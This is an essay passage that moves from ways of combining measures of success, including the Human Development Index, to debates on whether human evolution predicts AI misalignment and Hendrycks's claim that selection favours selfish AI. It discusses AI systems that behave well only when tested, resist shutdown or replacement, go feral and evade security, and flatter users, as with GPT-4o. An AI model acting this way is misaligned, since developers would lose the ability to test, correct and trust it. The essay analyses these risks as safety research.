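Overlapping measures cause a similar problem. If every member of A and B has the same body mass, adding biomass to the original comparison counts population size twice, and A wins by 2.33 to 1.80. The Composite Index of National Capability includes both total and urban population, so it counts urban residents twice.

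A weighted sum treats the measures as perfect substitutes, whatever the weights. A fixed gain on one measure makes up for a fixed loss on another, however little of the other is left. On the raw numbers, a lineage with a population of 13 and a welfare of zero would score higher than both A and B.

### Counting the measures that favour each side

One way to avoid units is to use only the order of the lineages on each measure, and to prefer whichever lineage leads on more measures. This can produce a cycle:

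| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | A | B | C |
| Control | B | C | A |
| Persistence | C | A | B |

Lineage A beats B on number and persistence, B beats C on number and control, and C beats A on control and persistence. Each lineage beats one rival and loses to the other, so none comes first overall. If someone compares two lineages and then matches the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of comparison can choose the result.

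The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this difficulty is general. He was writing about voters, but the proof also applies to measures. With three or more competitors, no rule based only on such orders can meet all of these conditions:

- It always gives a consistent ranking.
- It puts A above B whenever every measure does.
- It compares A and B without regard to how they rank against C.
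- It does not let one measure settle every comparison.

Counting the measures on which each side leads also ignores the size of each lead, so two small advantages always outweigh one large disadvantage. A lineage with 1% more members and 1% more land would beat one whose members live ten times as well.

### Multiplying the measures

Multiplying the measures gives a ranking that doesn't depend on their units. Population times welfare is 20 for A and 24 for B, so B wins, as it does on the total view of welfare. Counting the population in thousands would divide both scores by 1,000, and B would still win.

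But multiplication, like the total view, is sensitive to where zero lies. If researchers set the zero of welfare one point lower, welfare would be 3 for A and 7 for B, and A would win by 30 to 28. If they added the measures instead, the extra point would raise both totals equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Negative numbers also cause trouble, because the product of two negatives is positive. If someone multiplied growth by welfare, a lineage shrinking by 10% a year with a welfare of −10 would score 1, while a stable one with a welfare of 5 would score zero.

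The best-known multiplicative index is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses to rank countries. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) describe its three dimensions, which are health, knowledge and standard of living. Each gets an index from 0 to 1:

index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* lists the limits. Life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years, expected schooling from 0 to 18 years, average schooling from 0 to 15 years, and national income per head from $100 to $75,000. The education index is the ordinary average of the two schooling scores, and the income index uses the logarithm of income. The HDI is then the geometric mean of the three:

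HDI = (health × education × income)<sup>1/3</sup>

A country with a life expectancy of 60 has a health index of 40/65, or 0.62. If its income is $1,000 per head, its income index is 0.35. With an education index of 0.45, its HDI is about 0.46.

The geometric mean favours balance between dimensions, as it did between people in the earlier example. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.63, so it ranks above a country with 0.6 on all three. Its geometric mean is only 0.43, below the other country's 0.60. Until 2010, UNDP used the ordinary average, which let a high score on one dimension fully make up for a low score on another.

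The economist Martin Ravallion, in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, welcomed neither all of the change nor the way UNDP had presented it. He pointed out that most users would not notice that the new formula gave much less weight to longevity in poor countries, relative to rich ones. The following example uses today's limits to calculate how much extra income would keep a country's score the same if life expectancy fell by one year:

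| | Poor country | Rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 60 | 80 |
| Income per head | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Extra income needed, ordinary average | $107 (10.7%) | $5,361 (10.7%) |
| Extra income needed, geometric mean | $61 (6.1%) | $5,554 (11.1%) |

Under the ordinary average, a year of life is worth the same share of income in both countries. Under the geometric mean, that share is little more than half as large in the poor country as in the rich one, because the geometric mean rises most when the measure that is furthest behind improves. In the poor country that measure is income, so extra income counts for more and extra years of life count for less. The poor country's HDI could rise while its people died younger, as long as income per head grew fast enough.

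Ravallion found this puzzling in a series of reports that had promoted health for 20 years, and he suggested that UNDP might not have thought enough about which trade-offs were acceptable. His criticism also appeared in VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*.

Francisco Rodríguez defended the Human Development Index by arguing that such trade-offs were irrelevant to it, and that even calculating them was incorrect. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodríguez had also criticised the old index for assuming constant trade-offs. This reply seems decisive, because nobody can consistently prefer the new formula for its trade-offs and hold that trade-offs don't matter.

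However, fixing the trade-offs can make the ranking worse. According to *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, the alternative family of indices that Ravallion preferred has clearly more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. The paper traces each fault to an assumption and shows how to build an index that avoids both faults. People can test an index by both its trade-offs and its results, but they first need some idea of what a sensible answer looks like.

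### Putting survival first

Another approach is a threshold rule, which rejects any option with too low a chance of survival, however well it scores on other measures, and ranks the rest by those measures. The case for putting survival first is that extinction is permanent, while a lineage that survives a bad period may recover. *A Darwinian Guide to Surviving the Anthropocene* argues along these lines that people should focus less on economic principles of sustainability and more on evolutionary principles of survival.

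A threshold can make a tiny difference decisive. Suppose the rule requires a 99% chance of surviving each century, and two options have equal populations:

| | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving each century | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Welfare | 80 | 20 |
| Expected duration (centuries) | 91 | 111 |
| Welfare × expected duration | about 7,300 | about 2,200 |

The rule picks Y, although X has four times the welfare and its average duration is only about 18% shorter. Multiplying welfare by duration would favour X by more than three to one. Choosing Y may still make sense if its low welfare is temporary, but the choice is much harder to defend if Y's members will live badly for as long as the lineage lasts.

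The verdict also depends on the period chosen. A lineage with a 1% risk of extinction per century would pass a 90% survival threshold over one century but fail it over a hundred centuries.

No amount of welfare can make up for safety below the threshold, and extra safety above it makes no difference unless the rule includes safety again in the second step. A stricter version always ranks the safer option higher and uses other measures only to break ties. Under that version, any gain in safety, however small, would outweigh any loss of welfare, so in practice the other measures would hardly ever matter.

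### Whether to give one verdict at all

According to Desmond and Ramsey's summary, the philosopher Marion Hourdequin argues for keeping several concepts of success and against letting any scientific measure replace them all. Buskell adds that, for Hourdequin, there are several valid criteria of success even when people agree on an uncontroversial goal such as persistence. For instance, people who all want humanity to last could disagree about whether a few thousand survivors on one island would count as success.

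This view faces a difficulty because success implies the possibility of failure. Desmond and Ramsey ask how someone with a pluralistic concept of success could answer a person who rejects that concept, other than by appealing to moral intuitions. Adding a new concept of success whenever the existing ones give an unwelcome answer would be the change of standards that McShea warns against. Hourdequin's position can avoid this if people state their goal before they look at the results. For example, a conservation programme that set out to save a species has failed if the species dies out, even if it created many jobs.

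McShea doubts that there is an overall score for success, even if we consider only what evolution promotes. Nobody would know how to weight the candidate measures without a theory that combined them all, perhaps in a single equation. He therefore expects findings that a lineage is very successful by one standard and barely successful by another, rather than a "summary statistic".

Some of the candidate measures also rise in one group and fall in another. One of McShea's measures of complexity is the number of different kinds of parts, such as cell types or skull bones. The maximum number of cell types has risen over the history of animals, but the number of skull bones has fallen among vertebrates.

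Judging by what people approve of still leaves the question of how to combine the measures. McShea's example is that using resources efficiently could keep many people happy for a long time but might restrict what they can do with their lives. He thinks people may not know themselves well enough to say which combination is best.

The right weights would be hard to discover, as McShea argues, but people who must act can't always wait for them. Suppose a conservation agency can afford to save only one of two populations, so it must choose between A and B from the earlier example, and it cares only about population and welfare. If it adds the two measures and chooses B, it has treated a unit of population as worth no more than two-thirds of a unit of welfare, even if no one wrote down a weight.

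Leaving the weights unstated can also lead to waste. Suppose the agency gives up 6 units of population for 4 of welfare, moving from A to B. Later it gives up 4 units of welfare for 5 of population. It started with a population of 10 and a welfare of 2, and now has 9 and 2. Each decision might have looked reasonable, but together they leave the agency worse off even by the safest rule.

Institutions have other reasons to publish a single number. In *Measures of Human Development*, Alkire says institutions use international indices to attract policymakers' attention, expose poor performance and encourage change. These are good reasons to publish an index, but they don't show that its weights are right. In *World Bank research director critiques the new UN poverty index*, Ravallion (2010) accepts that poverty has several dimensions but asks whether that is a reason to combine them into one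 index.

A decision does not always require exact weights. If people agree that a unit of population is worth between 0.3 and 0.5 units of welfare, B beats A at every weight in that range. If their range is 0.5 to 0.9, it includes two-thirds, the weight at which A and B tie, so they must either narrow the range or accept that the measures do not settle the choice. They can still pick one by a vote or a coin toss, without claiming that it is more successful.

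## Whether evolution succeeded with humans, and what that says about AI

Some researchers treat human evolution as a test case for whether AI systems will pursue the goals developers train them towards. Whether these researchers judge that evolution succeeded with humans depends on what they think it selected for.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicts that AI systems will at some point start to work well in areas far beyond their training, and that their alignment (their pursuit of the goals their developers intended) will then fail. He calls this change the "sharp left turn".

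His main analogy uses inclusive genetic fitness, which counts an individual's own offspring plus the extra offspring it helps relatives to have, weighted by relatedness. A woman shares about half her genes with a daughter and a quarter with a niece, so helping her sister to raise two extra daughters counts as much as having one. Natural selection favoured human ancestors with high inclusive fitness, and this produced drives such as hunger and sexual desire, which often led to surviving children. When people later became able to reason about fitness, they kept following these drives instead of pursuing fitness, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without conceiving.

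Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), explains why abilities might carry over to new situations when goals do not. He argues that people discover their false beliefs when acting on them fails, but that nothing similar corrects unintended goals. An engineer with a wrong theory of rockets will see them crash, while a person who prefers travel to having children meets no such failure. In the same way, an AI system trained towards one goal could become very capable while pursuing another.

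### Cannell's count

Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), draws the opposite lesson. He scores species by how many copies of their genes exist, and claims that humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape. He shows no calculation, but population counts support the figure. The most numerous great ape species have a few hundred thousand members each, and 8 billion people outnumber a species of 300,000 by about 27,000 to one. People caused part of this gap by clearing the apes' forests.

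Cannell develops his argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with the pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre. For about 10,000 years, human brains have reshaped the world in pursuit of their own goals, which only roughly match fitness. If the mismatch had mattered much, humans should now score badly on fitness. They score extremely well, so Cannell concludes that it had little effect. Many individuals have no children, but he does not count this as failure because it is true of most species. He would count extinction as failure, for instance if a species became too intelligent to bother reproducing, but he knows of no ruins left by such a species.

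### The two genes

TekhneMakre objects that natural selection favours genes that increase their relative frequency in a population, not a high count. For example, it would favour a gene that helps its carriers to reproduce but makes everyone in the species reproduce less over a gene that does the reverse.

The following numbers are for an asexual population that mixes freely and would stay the same size without either gene. The effect on everyone grows in proportion to the gene's share of the population.

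| | Gene A | Gene B |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers' offspring compared with non-carriers' | 20% more | 20% fewer |
| Effect on everyone's offspring once all carry the gene | 25% fewer | 40% more |
| Population change per generation once all carry it | −10% | +12% |
| Change in the gene's share | 1% to 99% in about 50 generations | 99% to 1% in about 41 generations |

By the time Gene A takes over, the population has fallen by about 90%. Gene B disappears, even though a population that kept it would have grown.

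TekhneMakre says that this result depends on the species' niche having a fixed capacity. In this version it does not, because effects that are the same for everyone cancel out of the replicator equation. Fixed capacity does make the two measures agree, because a gene in a population that cannot grow can gain copies only by gaining share.

A commenter on Cannell's post rejects relative frequency as a measure of success, because a gene that cut a population from 1 million to 10 would get a perfect score if all ten survivors carried it. Cannell responds to the two-gene example by arguing that selection also acts between species and between local groups. A species full of genes like A is more likely to die out, and organisms have evolved defences against genes that spread at their carriers' expense. If local groups exchange few genes, a group where A spreads may collapse before A reaches the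 others.

Such selection exists, but TekhneMakre argues that nearly all the selection that shaped humans took place within species. The timescales support this. If a species lasts 2 million years and a generation takes 20 years, its members go through 100,000 generations of selection before the species dies out. Selection between local groups can work faster, but migration weakens it by carrying genes like A from one group to another.

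However, relative frequency cannot show that humanity has failed, because the shares of a gene's variants always add up to 100%, whether there are 10,000 people or 8 billion. The two-gene example shows that selection within a species does not optimize for a large population, but it provides no other way to score the species as a whole.

### Naming the target after the result

One objection in the discussion of Cannell's post is that anyone who treats the most extreme result of a search as its target will never find a failure. McShea warns of a related problem with long-term trends. As the number of groups grows, the highest value among them should rise even if nothing pushes values upwards, because a larger sample includes rarer extremes.

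Suppose that species' population sizes vary at random, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The most numerous of 10 species would typically have about 35 times the geometric mean population, the most numerous of 1,000 about 1,700 times, and the most numerous of a million about 70,000 times. So the existence of one very numerous species is not evidence that evolution promotes large populations.

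Chance alone does not explain why humans so outnumber the other great apes. There are only eight living species of great ape, including humans, and chance would typically give the largest about 26 times the average population. The human lead is much larger, and farming and technology could explain it.

The freedom to choose a measure afterwards is a bigger problem. If each of 20 unrelated measures is equally likely to put any of eight species first, a particular species has a 93% chance of leading on at least one. The marine bacterium *Pelagibacter*, with about 10<sup>28</sup> cells, outnumbers people by a billion billion to one, and trees far outweigh people. Humans have a better claim to first place if the measure is the energy a species controls, including the output of its engines and power stations.

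Cannell can fairly reply that he did not invent the measure of gene copies to flatter humans. But he defines a copy less strictly when discussing the future. Commenters suggest that people might replace DNA or move their minds onto computers, which would leave few genes in the usual sense. He answers that the information in DNA is what matters, and that computers could store and copy it.

Another commenter points out that the history of evolution fits many targets equally well. The target could be copies of DNA molecules, copies of DNA including those in accurate simulations, or copies of anything that does the same job as DNA. Everything that has happened so far counts the same under each of these targets, but a future without DNA could count as a success under one and a failure under another. Past success therefore cannot show which target people would go on serving.

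Kaj Sotala avoids the problem by arguing that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait in a particular environment, and was never a target. When soot darkened the trees on which England's peppered moths rest, dark moths became common because birds found them harder to see. When the air became cleaner, light moths became common again. Selection favoured the fitter moths both times, but the fitter colour changed with the environment.

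Sotala thinks selection gave people particular drives, such as a taste for sweet food and a wish to look after their children, which they still have. He therefore sees human history as weak evidence that an AI system would keep the values it was trained on. Byrnes agrees that the drives remain but thinks Sotala's account leaves out how much people's behaviour has changed.

### What people are trying to do

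The narrow form of Soares's argument requires only a process that selects for one thing and produces a creature that wants another, so it doesn't matter whether humans are evolutionary winners or failures. If only ten people existed, and they understood fitness but preferred other things, they would be as good an example as 8 billion.

Sperm donation is a good test of whether people want fitness for its own sake, because it can give a man many more children with little effort or expense. Few men do it, and Byrnes notes that if people did want fitness for its own sake, men would bid their life savings for the chance. Cannell replies that some donors go to great lengths, and that a few people have broken the law to father more children this way. TekhneMakre accepts that these people may be pursuing something close to fitness, but says there are very few of them.

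By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre no longer calls humans "misaligned with evolution", because evolution does not plan and has no goals for the future. TekhneMakre proposes two terms instead:

- An agent is selection-misaligned if a process selected strongly for one thing and the agent tries to achieve another.
- An agent is values-misaligned if another agent made it and its pursuits trample its maker's goals.

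Humans are selection-misaligned with evolution, but cannot be values-misaligned with it. An AI system could be both with respect to its developers, because they have goals and use a selection process to train it.

Cannell and TekhneMakre also disagree about whether predictions count as evidence. Cannell accepts only what has already happened, and so rejects predictions that people will stop copying their genes. TekhneMakre answers that people's present wishes are evidence too. In TekhneMakre's view, people developed technology for their own reasons and it happened to let them raise more children, so the large population does not show that they were pursuing fitness.

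Falling birth rates fit this explanation. If women have 1.5 children on average and 2.1 would keep the population steady, it will shrink to about 3% of its original size in ten generations. Selection could eventually raise birth rates again, but technology may change people's lives faster.

Cannell partly accepts present wishes as evidence. A commenter imagines researchers looking inside an AI system and finding that it plans to kill them. Cannell agrees that the mental states they observe would be valid evidence, even though the system has not acted yet. It is then hard to deny that what people say they want is evidence of what they will do.

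They also set different thresholds for success. One commenter guesses that the future will contain about 1% of the gene copies that people could make if they tried. Cannell does not consider that a failure, just as someone with $100 billion has not failed to get rich even if they could have made $100 trillion. He would count even a surviving population of a few million as a partial success. If AI systems treated human goals the same way, people might survive but lose most of what they could have had. Cannell's argument is about the risk of extinction, so it offers little reassurance about that outcome.

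### How closely AI training resembles evolution

Even if everyone agreed on whether evolution succeeded with humans, AI systems might develop differently. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope argues that human abilities grew suddenly for reasons specific to evolution. As he explains in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), when an animal of another species dies, nearly everything it learned is lost, so only genes carry information to the next generation. But humans began to pass on large amounts of knowledge through culture. AI developers already train models on the knowledge of earlier generations, so Pope does not expect a similar jump.

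Byrnes thinks this covers only part of how knowledge grows. People also judge which ideas make sense, discard the bad ones and build on the rest. He wrote in January 2025 that publicly available AI models did not do all of this to any significant degree. His argument is about systems that can, because each discovery gives them new options that their training did not cover.

He also thinks evolution is a loose analogy for AI training, and replaces it with a story about a designer called Ev. She builds humans 100,000 years ago, gives them drives that lead to high inclusive fitness in Africa at that time, and then leaves them alone until 2025. Her design work corresponds to writing an AI system's code and choosing its rewards, and a human lifetime of learning corresponds to training the system.

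When Ev returns, people play video games indoors, although she gave them curiosity so that they would explore their surroundings. They also take drugs to change the appetite and attention she designed. Byrnes points out that readers can imagine any final goal for Ev, so the question of whether she would be pleased has no answer. But she would be surprised, and AI developers could be surprised by their systems too.

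This seems a better analogy because it compares one designer with another and does not require evolution to have a goal. Its main weakness is that Ev never checks on her creations, while developers can test AI systems, examine their inner workings and supervise them. Byrnes accepts that supervision could make a large difference, but he is still mostly pessimistic, partly because a system that keeps making discoveries may change in ways that earlier tests cannot reveal.

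Beren Millidge argues that values may carry over to new situations better than abilities do. It is often easier to know what someone wants than how to achieve it. Byrnes, for example, says he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI system could learn such preferences from people before it gained the skills they apply to. This works only if the system is motivated to follow those preferences and remains so as its options change.

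### What the human case can show about AI

The human case shows that a process can select for something without producing a creature that wants it, even when the creature understands what the process selected for. Researchers have found a simpler version of this in AI. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end anyway. The agent's poor understanding of the game could explain this, but people's choices are harder to explain that way.

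Humans are a single case, so they cannot show how often such a difference in goals leads to disaster. A process that succeeds only one time in ten could still succeed on its first attempt. There is also a selection effect, because only a species that has survived so far can ask the question. Cannell acknowledges this but argues that the remains of other intelligent species would reveal failures. A commenter replies that intelligence may be so rare that no such remains exist, even if intelligent species often fail.

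Cannell's optimism also depends on there being many AI systems. He argues that a population can serve a goal well even if nearly all its members mostly pursue other things, because their other aims largely cancel out. Suppose each of 10,000 agents puts 10% of its effort into a shared goal and 90% into aims that point in random, independent directions. The random aims would have a net effect of only about 0.9% of total effort, compared with 10% for the shared goal. A single agent's other aims would outweigh the goal nine to one.

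Cannell accepts that his analogy fails if one AI system suddenly takes over the world. He compares this to a medieval person gaining magical powers, and gives a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness. Having many AI systems does not necessarily solve the problem, because if 10,000 instances of one model share the same unintended aim, their aims add up instead of cancelling out.

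## Counting AI systems and the selection acting on them

Ten thousand running copies of one model can count as 10,000 AI systems or as one. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and a company can then load the same weights onto as many computers as it has.

Suppose a company loads one model onto 500 servers, each working on 20 tasks at once. Each task counts here as a separate instance, because the tasks use the same weights but do not share memory. Customers combine the instances into AI agents, each with one instance to plan the work and four to carry it out.

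| Unit | During the day | At night, with half as many tasks | After a new model replaces the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Series of models | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sets of weights in use | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Instances | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Agents | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The first and last columns are the same even though the original model is gone, so you can't tell from any of these counts that it was replaced. Other changes affect only one count. If 300 customers each retrain the model slightly for their own use, there are 301 sets of weights, but there may be no more instances than before. The count also depends on the period, as it did for broiler chickens. If each task takes six minutes and the servers are always busy, the company runs 10,000 instances at a time but 2.4 million a day.

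Agents are especially hard to count because researchers define them differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) draws on these different definitions, combining elements that relate to a system's potential economic and scientific impact.

The best unit to count depends on the question. The number of instances or agents roughly indicates how much work AI systems are doing. The number of different sets of weights matters more to someone worried about a shared flaw, since all 10,000 instances would have it. Natural selection requires units that differ from one another and pass on their differences. Instances of one model have identical weights, so selection cannot favour the weights of one instance over those of another. It can act on different models, on the instructions and tools that people add to a model, or on companies.

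### Hendrycks's argument

The AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection will probably make the most influential AI systems selfish. His argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection occurs wherever three conditions hold, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others.
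2. AI systems meet all three conditions. Developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy the most successful.
3. Competition between companies and between states drives the selection. Anyone who refuses to use the most effective systems loses to rivals who do use them.
4. Selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the usual exceptions would not protect people. Animals often help their relatives, or others who can return the favour, but people are not related to AI systems and may eventually have little to offer them.

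Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents only to avoid getting caught. The second company's agents have more options, so Hendrycks expects them to do better. He also expects a system to last longer if its users have come to depend on it than if they can easily switch it off.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, to describe any system that behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. This includes a system that automates a task and leaves people without jobs. By this definition, the tractors that replaced horses were selfish too. The conclusion could therefore be true even if no AI system ever wanted power or resisted its owners, the behavior most people would fear on hearing the word.

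### Whether meeting the conditions is enough

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks applies them to web browsers, whose developers copied useful features from one another while Internet Explorer lost its users and died out. Many things that evolve cannot act by themselves, so he does not claim that all of them are dangerous. Meeting the conditions shows that selection occurs, but not how strong it is or which traits it favours.

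The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that a process can meet the conditions and still be very unlike typical biological evolution, in which small random mutations supply much of the variation and offspring inherit only from their parents. Computers can copy weights almost perfectly, so copying errors may supply little of the variation among AI systems. Developers can instead make large, deliberate changes with some idea of their effects. They also borrow improvements from rivals, so one system can inherit features from several lineages.

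Hendrycks holds that selection requires only some resemblance between one version and the next, not reproduction or exact copying. He bases this on the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

- z is the trait, for instance how often a model breaks rules, and z̄ is its average.
- w is the number of successors a model has, and w̄ is the average number.
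- Δz is the difference in the trait between a model and its successors.
- Cov is the covariance, which is positive if models with more of the trait have more successors, and E is the average over all models.

The first term is the effect of selection. The second covers every change that happens between one version and the next, including deliberate redesign.

Suppose half of all models break rules in 10% of tasks and half in 30%, for an average of 20%. The models that break rules more often get more done, so people make 1.2 successors for each of them and 1 for each of the others. Selection alone would raise the average to about 20.9%. But if developers also retrain every successor to break rules 3 percentage points less often, the average falls to about 17.9%. Natural selection is present, as Hendrycks says, but retraining outweighs it, so rule-breaking becomes less common.

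This correction works only if developers can tell how often a model breaks rules. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that lowered a car's emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. If retraining teaches models to behave well only when they recognise a test, developers will see the average rate of rule-breaking fall while the real rate rises.

The speed of selection depends on how long a generation takes. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could eventually go through many generations in minutes. A variant that gains 1% on its rivals in each generation needs about 920 generations to grow from 1% of the population to 99%. At one generation a minute, that takes about 15 hours. If a generation is instead the time between leading models, recently about seven weeks, the same growth takes more than 120 years. Some selection is faster, because developers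 test many candidates within those seven weeks. At present, though, most large changes in AI systems probably come from design.

### People as breeders

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals and plants. People can select for docility and obedience, and a harsh contest among docile systems does not have to produce a selfish winner. But they agree with Hendrycks that the result could be very dangerous if superintelligent AI systems "go feral", reproducing without human supervision.

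Hendrycks responds to the comparison by arguing that breeders who must beat their rivals are not free to choose. If a company picks the most profitable system because it would otherwise go out of business, competition has in effect determined the choice. He would therefore describe nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection. He makes a good point about the pressure on companies, but it does not show which traits that pressure favours. If customers pay more for obedient systems, competition will favour obedience.

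Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes and answers other objections from the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They argue that farmers selected for traits such as better milk, which did not make animals harder to control, while AI developers select for intelligence, which might make AI systems harder to control. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But chess programs are weak evidence about more general systems, because they cannot learn that they have an owner or an off switch.

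A system might also resist being switched off without having been selected to, because staying on helps it achieve almost any goal. Researchers call this argument instrumental convergence, and it would still need an answer if Hendrycks's evolutionary argument failed. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry objects that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

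Müller and his colleagues also doubt that there is a single breeder. Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can then copy and modify. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of about four months since January 2026. So not everyone with a fairly recent model has to follow a developer's preference for docile systems. Some users may select for systems that hold people's attention or get past filters.

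Boudry answers that dogs also had thousands of breeders, whose different tastes produced different breeds instead of one aggressive kind. This argument works for traits on which people's tastes differ, but less well if nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as a system that finishes its task without stopping to ask permission.

Two experiments help show the difference between breeding and blind selection. In Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody judged them, and some evolved into parasites that used other programs' code to reproduce. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), AI agents rewrite their own code, and those that do well on two sets of programming problems are more likely to have successors. Müller and his colleagues think this brings AI closer to blind selection. Boudry replies that people still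 choose the problems. They do, but a benchmark rewards any method that raises the score, including ones its designers did not foresee.

The comparison with breeding also becomes weaker if AI systems take over the breeder's work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes three futures that Anthropic considers possible, including one in which AI systems design their own successors. People still review code at Anthropic, but their reviews have become a bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, and a bottleneck like that gives a company a reason to check less.

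### If AI systems go feral

Müller and his colleagues warn that trying to destroy feral AI systems could make them tougher. Incomplete antibiotic treatment kills the most vulnerable bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply. In the same way, a security program that catches 99% of self-copying AI systems leaves the ones best at hiding.

Boudry accepts this and thinks that such systems will probably exist at some point. But he expects a contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. He argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey, though he notes that humans helped to wipe out many large mammals. That exception may be the most relevant case, because humans were much more intelligent than their prey. Boudry answers that feral AI systems would have to compete with domesticated ones as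 well as with people. The outcome would then depend on whether the domesticated systems are at least roughly as capable as the feral ones and stay loyal.

### Companies as the unit of selection

Much of the competition that Hendrycks describes is between companies, so selection may act on companies more than on AI systems. Selection among models can favour a trait that selection among companies works against. For example, a model that is good at persuading its owner not to replace it would last longer, but its owner would fall behind rivals that upgrade.

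Selection among companies is slow if it requires them to fail, because only a few companies build the most capable models and they may last for decades. It is faster if managers copy their rivals. Either way, it favours systems that serve the company, which may not be good for anyone else. A company could do well with a model that obeys it perfectly and deceives its customers.

Competition can produce safe products when failures are easy to see. Hendrycks reports that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years, and he credits regulation. Boudry and Friederich use aviation and nuclear energy to examine whether a competitive market must produce dangerous AI systems. However, a model's hidden aims, unlike a plane crash, may never be discovered.

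### What users and developers select for

Many businesses delegate work to AI systems. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business uses of its programming interface were automation, compared with about 50% of uses of its chat service. In a January 2026 update, Anthropic found that people learned from Claude or worked through tasks with it in just over half of chats, while most uses of the programming interface were still automation.

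This fits Hendrycks's expectation that companies will give AI systems more independence, but a system can be independent without being selfish. The data cover only how one company's customers use Claude, and do not show which models those customers abandoned or why.

OpenAI's GPT-4o is a clearer case of selection for an undesirable trait. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update that had made the model flatter its users, days after releasing it. Users' choices had favoured the flattery. OpenAI said it had begun using their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and that users who tried the update had seemed to like it.

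A few months later, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to the old model and protested, so the company soon restored it for paying customers. Hendrycks had suggested in 2023 that emotional attachment would make people resist shutting a system down, as it did here. But the effect was limited, because OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT about six months later, in February 2026.

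Boudry sees the overall trend as domestication working well. Developers retrain models that deceive people, so deception lowers the chance that a model becomes the basis for the next version. He also cites the policy researcher Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has given companies strong reasons to improve alignment and that newer models score better on alignment tests. These are reasons to doubt that competition always makes AI systems more selfish. They are weaker evidence about undetected deception, since a deceptive model could also score well if it recognised the test.

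### How many agents and instances there are

In September 2026, Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one of its internal platforms. The figure excludes agents run by Anthropic's customers and other companies. It doesn't show how much the agents achieved, how closely people supervised them, or how many different models they used, and all of them could share one set of weights.

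Outsiders can't easily check such figures. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, evidence about automating AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that companies and others could track over time, such as capital's share of research spending. These would show more about the effects of automation than a count of agents.

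Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, has more than doubled since late 2025. This shows that agents are spreading to more projects, but not how many agents there are, because a project with one agent counts as much as a project with 500.

Nobody has a census of instances, but we can estimate how many a given set of computers could run. For example, according to Epoch AI's data, Alibaba trained a version of its Qwen3 model with about 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. The model uses 22 billion of its weights to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Each of those weights requires about two operations, so a token takes about 44 billion. An instance that produces 50 tokens a second therefore needs about 2.2 trillion operations a second.

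If training took 90 days, the computers performed about 6.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. At the same efficiency, they could run about 280,000 instances, each producing 50 tokens a second. Computers usually work less efficiently when producing text than when training, and at a tenth of the efficiency they could run only 28,000. If each instance produced 10 tokens a second, both numbers would be five times as large.

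In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, similarly estimated that the computing power needed to train a future AI system as capable as a person could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. His estimate assumed far more computing power than Alibaba used for Qwen3. Both calculations give a maximum, and the real number of instances also depends on how much work people have for them.

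### How quickly models replace one another

Epoch AI also combines scores from more than 50 tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI finds that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the new leaders stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. Among these leaders, OpenAI's o1 stayed on top longest, at 98 days.

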